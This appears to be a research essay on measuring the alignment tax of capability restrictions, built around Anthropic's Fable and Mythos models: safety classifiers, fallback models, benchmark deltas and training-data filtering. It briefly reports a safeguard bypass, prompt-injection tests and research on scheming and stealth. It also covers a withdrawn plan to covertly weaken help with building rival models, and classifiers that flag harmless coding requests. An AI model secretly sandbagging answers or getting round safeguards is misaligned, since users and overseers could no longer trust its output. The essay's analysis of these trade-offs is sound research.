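# Estimating the alignment tax of capability restrictions on frontier models

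## What withholding a capability costs, and compared with what

Developers of large AI models sometimes impose capability restrictions, which withhold from users an ability that a model has or could have been given. The usual motive is to prevent misuse. For example, a model that can find and exploit software flaws helps the engineers who patch them, but it would also help attackers. A restriction also takes the ability away from people with harmless purposes, and it may lose the developer sales. Nobody has an agreed way of estimating that loss, partly because the evidence is thin and partly because people compare the restricted model with different things.

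Exploit writing is the clearest current case. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2, a model that does not give users exploits (working code that turns a software flaw into a break-in), penetration tests or most kinds of biology research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), separate AI systems called safety classifiers check requests and outputs and stop the ones they judge dangerous. An older model then answers as a fallback (Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology).

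Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so the capabilities blocked in Fable are still in the model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos and pass a check, an arrangement called trusted access. Some Mythos versions still have safeguards. When version 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity blocks for its security partners, and planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cybersecurity ones still on.

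Developers can also switch off persistent memory, the information an assistant keeps from one session and uses in later ones. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* explains that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with outside tools, depend on this memory to carry context across sessions. The loss from switching it off may grow as models improve. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, access to a file of their own notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

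A developer could also require a model to stop after a set number of hours until a person has reviewed its work. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes a run that such a cap would affect, in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system and more than 1,000 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task) wrote and tested code around the clock for eight days. The resulting system boots on a laptop. The loss from a one-day cap would differ greatly depending on whether it ruled out such a run or split it into eight pieces with a human check between them.

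Some researchers would withhold memory, self-knowledge or long-range planning because they fear that a model might pursue aims of its own, rather than because people might misuse it. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, treat stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running) as prerequisites for scheming, which means covertly pursuing an objective the developer did not intend. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose a "Scientist AI" that only computes probabilities for answers to questions and has no situational awareness, persistent goals or long-term plans. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes filtering out documents about how models work inside and how developers catch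 misaligned ones, and predicts that this would barely reduce general capability. (It would presumably make models somewhat worse at machine-learning work, which many customers pay for.) On memory, Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that a model which picks up new beliefs in use may drift away from the behaviour its developer instilled, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that developers can curate training data but not what a model encounters after release. Herd also expects agents that learn on the job to have a large economic advantage, so the ability that raises this safety concern is also commercially valuable.

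### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is any loss of performance, extra effort or delay that comes from making an AI system safe. The *Alignment Tax* entry on the LessWrong forum describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its performance. The entry credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with identifying two ways to deal with a tax between these extremes: getting developers and governments to accept it, or doing research to reduce it.

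In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and pay for human raters. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one fit to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike estimated that it would take about three months once the tools existed.

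All three taxes apply to Fable 5. The performance tax falls on users at each fallback. For the development tax, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also gave a first Mythos model to a small group of security partners in April but delayed general release until June, while it built safeguards it considered strong enough.

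Leike also suggested expressing a performance tax in money by counting the extra computing the safer model needs to match the old performance. If it has to make two attempts at every task and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten, total computing rises from 1 to 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, a tax of 30 percent. (Leike's post gives 40 because it counts the first of the four attempts as extra.) This method works for a model that has become slightly worse, but not for a blocked capability, because Fable is not supposed to produce an exploit however many times a user retries.

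The more usual measure is a difference in test scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre the model's weights before safety training and θ_safe the weights after it.

The worst problem with applying this formula to a capability restriction is that it treats every lost point alike. A model that is meant not to write exploits should do badly on a test of exploit writing, and Anthropic presented it as a success that Fable 5's classifiers kept the model from making any progress on such tasks. Losses in other domains are unintended. After outside researchers found a way around the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to close the gap, and the company concedes that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Subtracting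 one average score from another combines the intended and unintended losses. But an analyst cannot simply exclude the intended losses, because the restriction also hurts defenders who need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

The formula also compares two sets of model weights, which a classifier doesn't change, so taken literally it gives a tax of zero for everything Fable's classifiers do. Testing the whole deployed system fixes this, but the result still depends on how much importance the test's designers chose to give each task, whether or not anyone does that task for a living.

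### A formula that fits restrictions better

A more useful quantity starts from what people do with the model:

C = Σ_t (s_t × p_t × v_t) − R

The sum runs over tasks t, and its parts call for different evidence.

- s_t is the share of use: how much of a user's work with the model consists of task t. Usage records estimate it, though they run low for restricted tasks, because people stop bringing a model the work it keeps turning away.
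- p_t is the chance that the restriction takes effect on that task. For a classifier this is a trigger rate, which comes from the same records or from running sample requests through the classifier. With memory switched off, p_t is 1 for any task that builds on an earlier session. With a cap on unattended work, it is the share of runs that would have outlasted the cap.
- v_t is the value lost when the restriction does take effect. Where there is a fallback, this is the gap between two models' answers and not the gap between an answer and nothing. Benchmark comparisons give it in points, trials with users in hours or finished tasks, and price data in money.
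- R is what users recover by other means, after subtracting what the detour costs them. They may add software that stores notes for a model without memory, or take the blocked request to a rival. Studies of such tools, and records of customers who leave, are the evidence here.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of a software company's work with the model is ordinary coding and 10 percent is security testing. The classifier fires on 1 percent of coding tasks, and those tasks lose 30 percent of their value. It fires on 80 percent of security tasks, and those lose half their value. Coding then contributes a loss of 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.3, or about 0.3 percent of the total value of the work, and security contributes 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4 percent. If the company can recover half of the security loss by using a rival's model, its total loss is about 2.3 percent. A security firm with the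 proportions reversed loses 36 percent before any recovery. Because the same restriction affects the two firms so differently, a single figure for the loss would not describe either one accurately.

The formula leaves out burdens that exist even when no safeguard is triggered. Sun and colleagues note that safeguards applied while a model is running invariably add delay and complexity, which affect every request, including those the safeguards allow. Distrust is harder to measure. At launch, Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's help with building rival frontier models without telling the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The formula counts that as almost no loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major AI release, objected in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that far more people could worry about such tampering than were affected by it, since any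 odd answer about machine learning would now look suspicious. Within 48 hours, Anthropic reversed the policy and made the safeguard visible. It said that this would mean stopping more harmless requests, because users can probe a safeguard they can see.

### The choice of baseline

"Value lost" is defined only relative to a baseline, which is what the user would otherwise have had. Fable has at least four candidate baselines.

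An engineer would naturally compare a restricted model with the same model without restrictions, because this isolates the effect of the safeguards. Mythos 5 makes that comparison possible for Fable 5, and Anthropic says the two perform effectively the same in the more than 95 percent of sessions with no fallback. Most customers, however, could never have bought Mythos. This is central to Mowshowitz's argument: "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos. The alternative is Opus." On this view, people who complain that the classifiers send them back to Opus in 5 percent of cases should compare that with using Opus all the time.

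Withholding a capability can also be compared with releasing the model later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company launched with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because waiting for narrower safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". That estimate looks about right, since the much narrower biology classifier arrived on 7 August, 59 days after launch. It might have taken longer without a launch, because Anthropic keeps 30 days of Fable traffic partly to find false positives. For a short time there was no release at all. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models, and Anthropic, which could not check users' nationality, suspended them for everyone until 1 July.

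Customers can also compare a restricted model with competitors' products. When Anthropic investigated the bypass that led to the June suspension, it found that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration that Fable had. Because a determined customer can switch to another model, blocking that task causes them little inconvenience and adds little safety.

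Whether a restriction counts as a loss or a gain can depend on which of these comparisons is used. In the table, again with invented numbers, a year of work is worth 120 with the unrestricted new model, 110 with a competitor's model and 100 with the developer's older model. The restricted model falls back to that older model on 5 percent of the programmer's tasks and 90 percent of the biologist's, so a year of work with it is worth 119 to the programmer and 102 to the biologist.

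| Baseline | Cost to the programmer | Cost to the biologist |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, unrestricted (120) | 1 | 18 |
| Competitor's product (110) | −9 | 8 |
| Older model (100) | −19 | −2 |

A negative cost is a gain, so the biologist has either lost a good deal or gained slightly, depending only on the comparison. Comparing with a delayed release combines the rows. During the delay, both users would have only the older model, so releasing early with broad safeguards is a gain to them. After that, the comparison is with the same model under narrower safeguards, and the broad safeguards are a loss for as long as the developer keeps them in place.

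The older-model row needs a correction for price. Mowshowitz points out that Fable 5 was slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8 and came with the data-retention rule, drawbacks that would easily outweigh a gain of 2. But Opus 4.8 stayed on sale, so the biologist could ignore Fable. A well-informed customer therefore cannot lose much relative to the older-model baseline.

Mowshowitz seems right about the decision Anthropic faced in June, if the company would not have released the model with weaker safeguards. That is a lot for an outsider to assume. Any restriction appears to sacrifice nothing when the developer can declare that the alternative was no release, and an Anthropic product lead told TechSpot that this design emerged as the best "out of all the different approaches", so there were others. The right baseline depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to loosen a classifier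 should compare with the looser classifier, someone deciding whether to release at all should compare with the older model, and someone forecasting sales should compare with competitors.

### Who bears the cost

Restrictions also cost the developer money, through safeguard staff, computing for the classifiers and lost business. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach models through an API can easily switch. The same post gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted than either. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted Joseph Perla, founder of a company that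 routes requests between AI models, as saying that users wanted to rely less on Claude in part because of its interventions. This is one person's report, and Perla's business depends on customers wanting to switch between models.

A restriction can also disadvantage users while benefiting the developer. Fable's safeguards stop requests that look like attempts to copy its abilities into another model or to build a rival frontier model. Anthropic gives safety reasons for this. Mowshowitz thinks it could equally be called a competitive stance, and considers that legitimate too.

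The main loss to society is the work that nobody does because of the restriction, so adding up these costs doesn't measure it. When a customer switches developers, one gains the sale that the other loses, and the public may lose nothing, or may lose some of the safety that the restriction was meant to provide. Anthropic reports that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and said in its August statement that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. If the tenfold figure holds up elsewhere, the delay to new medicines could outweigh any financial loss to Anthropic, and would mostly affect patients who have never used the product. That delay has to be weighed against the harm that the restriction prevents, most of which would also fall on people outside the company and its customers.

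The word "usefulness" needs care here. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that when an observer and a developer want different things, "usefulness" is naturally read as value according to the developer's own decision procedure, and "safety" as value according to the observer. A patient's lost year therefore counts toward usefulness only to the extent that the developer cares about it or can charge for it.

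### Can the tax be negative?

Some people in the field argue that it is outdated to see safety as a trade-off against performance, because alignment work often makes models better. The standard example is the training that turned raw text predictors into assistants. Leike reports that human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This negative alignment tax is welcome because developers will adopt such a method out of self-interest.

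This training teaches the model both to do what the user asks and to decline dangerous requests, so a gain from the first can hide a loss from the second. Capability restrictions consist almost entirely of the second kind of training. A fair test of the safety training would compare the assistant with one trained only to be helpful. Leike also cautions that the preference figure leaves out content restrictions, which may carry their own alignment tax.

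*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) represents safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal states, and assumes that safety training shifts those states by a limited distance B. The tax rate on capability i is then τ_i = ⟨v, c_i⟩², the squared cosine of the angle between the safety direction v and the capability direction c_i. When the two directions are at right angles, the rate is zero and safety training does not reduce the capability. Rates differ between tasks, which agrees with the practice of summing over tasks. In Young's account, the tax is negative if the improvement a developer wants in a capability already points partly towards safety, because the two then improve together.

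Squaring the projection discards its sign, which matters for interpreting the rate. When the two directions coincide, the rate is 1 and Young's equation for the trade-off reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Young, however, reads a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. The rate measures how entangled the two are, but whether the entanglement helps or hurts depends on the sign of the projection. Once the sign is included, the theory allows negative taxes for training-time restrictions, which a developer builds into the weights.

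Inference-time restrictions are added when the model is used. Those that consist of a classifier or a disabled feature do not shift the model's internal states in this way, and the objection to a negative tax is strongest for them. A classifier can let an answer through or replace it with a weaker model's, and either takes time, so the restricted model can hardly do better than the same model unrestricted. Some users may be better off with the quicker, cheaper Opus, but they could have chosen it without the restriction. The negative entries in the table are consistent with this, because they come from access to a stronger model that the restriction made its developer willing to release. Counting them as a negative alignment tax requires showing that the developer would otherwise have withheld the model.

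## Benchmark scores of the same model with and without its restrictions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Running a restricted and an unrestricted version of a model on the same benchmark gives a benchmark delta, the difference between their scores. This is probably the easiest evidence to gather about a restriction's alignment tax, because it requires neither users nor sales figures. But the comparison is easy to get wrong. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* explains that a score can change dramatically with the model, its settings, the harness (the software that runs the model through the tasks) or the method of scoring. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 therefore reveals little about safeguards, because the two models also had different training.

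Fable and Mythos make a much better pair, since Anthropic (2026) built both on identical weights. If a tester uses the same harness, settings and scoring for both, only the safeguards and chance can separate their scores. In a run where no safeguard takes effect, Fable and Mythos are the same system, so any true difference must come from the other runs:

Δ = f × d

Here Δ is the benchmark delta, f is the share of runs in which a safeguard takes effect, and d is the average number of points lost in those runs. Anyone who knows Δ and f can calculate d and tell whether Δ is small because safeguards rarely took effect or because they did little damage when they did.

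### The published pairs

Anthropic published both models' scores on four benchmarks in its June system card, the document of test results that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 added a fifth benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with scores for both generations. The SWE-bench tests use real software-engineering problems, OSWorld-Verified involves operating a computer, and Terminal-Bench involves completing tasks by typing commands. All scores are percentages, and Fable's include answers from a fallback model.

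| Benchmark | Mythos | Fable | Delta | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (version 5) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 | 69.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (version 5) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 88.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified (version 5) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (version 5) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 | 82.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (version 5) | 45 | 42 | 3 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (version 5.1) | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 | – |

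The safeguards barely lower scores on the first three benchmarks. The Terminal-Bench losses are also small in points, but they are large relative to Mythos 5's improvement over Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 beats Opus 4.8 by 11.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, and the safeguards remove about 3 percent of that lead. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the lead is only 5.3 points, and the safeguards remove 70 percent of it.

The 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 drew comment because the benchmark mostly covers subjects other than security. Its 66 tasks emphasize areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making code run faster on graphics chips. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) argues that Fable 5.1 lost these points on work that the safeguards were never meant to affect. Anthropic's description of the benchmark is a summary, so a few of the tasks may involve security. But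 Anthropic largely concedes the point in a footnote that paddo quotes, which attributes the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic ran the test before it had finished the safeguards it shipped, in which case the gap overstates what customers lost at launch.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores for version 5.2 of both models, but on different benchmarks. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on FrontierSWE v2, a set of very long engineering tasks, and 51.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science. Help Net Security reported that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent between 5.1 and 5.2, so the gap between the models on a test like Terminal-Bench 4.0 has probably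 narrowed, but any figure for the change would be a guess.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1 in detail

For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic also published the share of runs with a fallback, which makes it possible to calculate d. A safeguard stopped Fable in 20.9 percent of its runs, and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If the safeguards had fired at random, and Opus 4.8 had done as well in those runs as it does on the whole benchmark, Fable's score would have been

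0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

That is a loss of 1.1 points, compared with 3.7 for Fable. Dividing 3.7 by 0.209 gives a loss of about 18 points per affected run, more than three times the overall 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

One likely reason is that the safeguards target security work, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. If the tasks that trigger the classifiers require related skills, Opus 4.8 is a worse substitute on those tasks than its average score suggests. This could explain the whole loss. A lead of 18 points on the affected runs would mean that 21 percent of the runs account for 70 percent of Mythos's total advantage. Such a concentration is believable for classifiers aimed at the abilities that most distinguish the new model.

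The handover may also hurt performance. Opus 4.8 took over partway through and kept the task until the end, so it inherited files and a plan that it might not have chosen. It may also have run short of time, since Anthropic later described older versions of Terminal-Bench as very sensitive to time limits. But it also inherited any correct work the stronger model had already done.

Anthropic could separate these explanations without new runs, because Mythos, Fable and Opus all attempted the same 89 tasks. It would only need to compare how often Opus 4.8 solved the affected tasks from the start with how often it solved them after taking over. If the rates are similar, the choice of tasks explains the loss. If Opus did clearly better from the start, restarting a stopped task would be better for users than handing it over.

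A safeguard that triggers does not necessarily hand the rest of the task to a fallback model. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from only its compiled version and documentation. When Anthropic compared single agents with teams of agents on this benchmark, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72 percent of Fable 5.1's attempts, but under 1 percent of all turns. Counting the share of attempts that triggered the safeguard would make this restriction look far more disruptive than the one on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though the fallback model did very little of the work.

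### How much of the gap is chance

Both explanations assume that the gap is real, but there are too few runs to be sure. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 five times on each of the 89 tasks, or 445 runs per model. The card does not state the number for Fable 5, but 445 is very likely, because 93 out of 445 runs is 20.9 percent and no whole number of runs gives that percentage with one to four attempts per task.

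If each run either passes or fails, a score p from n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.5 points for Mythos and 1.7 for Fable. The standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.7²), or about 2.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the delta runs from −0.8 to 8.2. The results are compatible with no loss and with a loss twice as large as the one observed. They are also compatible with the 1.1-point loss expected from a random mix, so the 18 points per affected run may need no special explanation. The gap is 16 or 17 runs, compared with the five expected from a random mix.

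Repeated tests of other models vary by similar amounts. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, measured 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic measured 83 percent with the same configuration. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 scored 42.0 in Anthropic's runs and 44.5 on the public leaderboard. That 2.5-point difference is almost as large as the 3-point difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

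The version 5.1 gap rests on more runs, 660 for Mythos and 990 for Fable. Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points per model, from which paddo concludes that the gap is real. By the same method as above, the interval for the 5.1-point gap runs from about 0.3 to 9.9 points, which supports that conclusion only narrowly. The footnote is better evidence, because Anthropic can see which tasks its safeguards intervened on. On SWE-bench Verified, with 500 problems and five runs of each, the gap is 0.5 points, less than its standard error of about 0.6.

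These calculations treat the runs as independent, but they aren't, because each task is run several times. Both models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic found that a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80 percent of the time or at most 20 percent of the time, so most of the uncertainty there comes from which tasks are included, not from chance variation between runs of the same task. If half of the variance on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from the tasks, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.3 to 1.6 points, and a difference of 3.7 points becomes hard to attribute to chance.

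But that smaller error applies only to these 89 tasks. The 93 affected runs could come from as few as 19 of them, and a different set of terminal tasks might contain ten or thirty that look like hacking. This adds uncertainty to any estimate for terminal work in general, and more attempts at the same tasks would not reduce it.

Even for the fixed set, reducing the standard error of the delta to one point by repetition alone would take about 2,400 runs per model under the simple formula, or 27 attempts at each task. Distinguishing a loss of 1.1 points from chance would take nearly 8,000 runs per model.

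Because the weights are identical, a tester could make the comparison with less compute by running Mythos with the classifiers on but unable to intervene. Whenever a classifier fired, the tester would copy the state of the task and have Mythos finish one copy and Opus 4.8 the other. Runs in which no classifier fired would count for both systems, so they would add no noise to the comparison. With 93 splits and pass rates of around 70 and 50 percent, the standard error of the overall difference would be about 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 from two separate sets of 445 runs.

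### How to score an intervention

When a safeguard stops a run, the tester can count the run as a failure, grade the fallback model's output, or treat the run as a refusal and exclude it from the score. This choice can affect the score more than sampling error does.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results under two of these rules for the same runs. Vals AI, an independent model tester, ran Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated the scores, counting every fallback-assisted task as a failure. A fallback model helped with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 195 of 262 on SRE Bench (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). The published percentages imply that 16 of the 23 assisted tasks succeeded on Terminal-Bench and 32 of the 195 on SRE Bench, so the score under the third rule can also be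 calculated.

| Treatment of fallback-assisted tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 79.0 | 10.7 |
| Mark the fallback model's work | 85.0 | 22.9 |
| Leave out | 86.5 | 41.8 |

On SRE Bench, the highest figure is almost four times the lowest. Leaving tasks out inflates the model's score if the remaining tasks are easier, which may well be the case here because they make up only a quarter of the benchmark. Scores on other tests barely change. For example, counting assisted tasks as failures lowers the score on Vals AI's legal research benchmark from 55.3 to 54.3.

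How to score runs in which a safeguard fires depends on whose loss the tester wants to measure. Anthropic's apps switch to the fallback model automatically, so scoring that model's work reflects what users get. In the API, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a reason, and software companies have to set up any fallback themselves. For a company that has not done so, zero is the accurate score. Scoring those runs as zero in Fable 5's June results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would put its score at 79.1 at most, even if Fable had passed every run in which no safeguard fired. The delta would then be at least 8.9 points, compared with the published 3.7.

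Anthropic's scoring of interventions varies by benchmark. In the September card, an intervention on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld-Verified, scores zero. On Toolathlon, a test of using many software tools, the fallback model completed all or part of 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 runs and Anthropic graded the results, but it counted four other runs as failures because the classifiers had ended them. In the ProgramBench comparison of agents and teams, Opus 5 was the only fallback, although the product hands cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic discloses all of this and warns that those ProgramBench scores are better for comparing harnesses than as absolute measures. Averaging the differences between restricted and unrestricted scores across these benchmarks would combine quantities that mean different things.

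On Toolathlon, Fable 5.1's score rises by 3.7 points if one success in three attempts is enough, while the score of Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested without safeguards, rises by 6.8. This difference would be expected if retries help with chance failures but not with tasks where a classifier fires every time. However, the two models belong to different generations, so something else may explain it.

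### Missing scores

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wanted both models' scores on every benchmark, to see where the safeguards intervene. The June card's summary of capability scores has 26 rows, and only four give scores for both models. Another 15 give only Mythos's score, and seven give only Fable's.

The missing scores are not random either. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of ProgramBench because the cyber classifiers block its core task, reconstructing how a compiled program behaves. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers saw a 100 percent fallback rate on the benchmark. Mythos 5 scored 84 to 93 percent, depending on the number of attempts, and Opus 4.8 scored 79 to 88. If Fable 5 would have matched Opus 4.8, it would have lost about 5 points relative to Mythos 5. The four deltas in the June card average 1.1 points, and adding this one raises the average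 to 1.9.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, among the tests that fallbacks affected most. Anthropic's June card gives a GPQA score only for Mythos 5.

When a safeguard blocks nearly every request, the fallback model's score can substitute for the restricted model's missing score. In June, most biology requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8. On BioMysteryBench, which asks a model to work out answers from raw biological data, Opus 4.8 trailed Mythos 5 by 3.5 points on problems that human experts can solve and by 6.1 points on problems they cannot. By September, Opus 5 was the fallback for biology. Across the ten life-science scores that Anthropic gives for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 trails by 1.4 points on average. It is 9.1 points behind at finding errors in laboratory protocols and 7.7 points ahead on the harder BioMysteryBench problems.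 A better fallback model can therefore shrink the measured loss, or reverse it on some tests, without changing what the classifiers block. These figures assume that Opus 5 answers every request passed to it, though its own safeguards may block some.

Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's offensive cybersecurity tests when its fallback was switched off. The restrictions are intended to cause this loss. With the fallback on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Neither result measures performance on harmless work.

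A more informative pair of scores would come from a permitted task that closely resembles a forbidden one. Since version 5.1, Anthropic has let Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code while still blocking exploits. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark measures this skill on 1,829 known vulnerabilities. Help Net Security gives scores of 89.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with safeguards disabled. A score for Fable 5.2 would show how much of the permitted work its safeguards allow in practice.

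Safety tests can also compare the two versions, and the restricted one sometimes does worse. The September card includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to paddo, in one test against a strong automated attacker, 64 percent of the requests to Fable 5.1 went to a fallback model. Every successful attack came through a fallback, and none of the 2,826 answers that Fable gave itself led to one. This does not show that Mythos 5.1 would have resisted the same attacks, because the classifiers presumably sent the most suspicious requests to the fallbacks. But Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.1 on its own to be a little better aligned than Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks, since Mythos turns down some requests that the older models accept. A restriction can therefore reduce safety in one area while improving it in another.

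### From points to real losses

Real work may trigger the safeguards less often than a benchmark does. The safeguards intervened in 20.9 percent of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but in fewer than 5 percent of the real sessions in Anthropic's early data. If an affected session loses the same 18 points as an affected run, the average loss across sessions is below 0.9 points, about a quarter of the benchmark delta. For someone who works mainly in a terminal, the benchmark delta may be the better estimate of the loss.

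How much a point matters also varies. A drop from 88.0 to 84.3 percent raises failures from 12 to 15.7 per hundred tasks, an increase of 31 percent. People will notice that increase if they have to find and repair each failure, but they may hardly notice it if a test catches failures automatically and another attempt costs a few cents. Point losses can also be a poor guide to usefulness. In biology, the losses on BioMysteryBench were only 3.5 and 6.1 points, yet Anthropic still considered Fable unusable for professional research in August.

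The agents in these tests also have little opportunity to use the workarounds that users find, so the score difference overstates the loss to the extent that those workarounds succeed. It understates the loss when the fallback model succeeds but the user is worse off in other ways, for instance because they have to check its work more carefully, since the benchmark still counts that run as a full success.

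## Measured costs of restrictions built in during training and restrictions added at use

The gap between Fable's and Mythos's scores reflects only the safeguards that Anthropic adds when a model is used. A developer can also restrict a model during training, which changes who is affected by the lost performance and makes the loss much harder to measure.

### Where a restriction can sit

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The earliest possible restriction is to filter certain material, such as virology papers, out of that collection. Alternatively, the developer can keep the papers but confine what the model learns from them to a marked part of the network, then delete that part after training.

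Unlearning and refusal training are both restrictions built in during training. After pretraining, a model's knowledge of a subject is spread throughout its weights. Unlearning is further training meant to degrade that knowledge while preserving the rest. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline requests for it.

When a model is in use, a developer can steer it by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, or load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what the model can do for some users only. Safety classifiers can check requests and answers. The developer can also leave a feature such as memory or web access out of the product, which requires no training.

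### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for some. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, removing 8.4 percent of the pretraining collection. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about dual-use biology, and scored no better than chance when they had to answer without seeing a list of options. The researchers saw no loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

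Filtering took less than 1 percent as much arithmetic as training, but it used a larger share of machine time. It occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,900 chip-hours, though the chips may have been idle for some of that time because part of the filter runs on ordinary processors. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) puts a training run of this size at about 20,000 chip-hours. A developer can reuse the filtered text for later models. The loss of harmless text may matter more than the computing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the filter's precision at 44 percent, so more than half of the documents it removed were harmless.

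*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team pretrained pairs of medium-sized models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, where guessing scores 25 percent, filtering lowered the score from 33.7 to 30.8. Scores on prose, code, general knowledge and harmless chemistry and biology did not drop significantly, while mathematics scores rose at some filter settings and fell at others. These results are encouraging, but they show the effects of a fairly mild restriction, since filtering removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing. A stricter filter would presumably reduce useful capabilities more, and the team found that an over-aggressive one mainly damages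 performance on harmless chemistry and biology.

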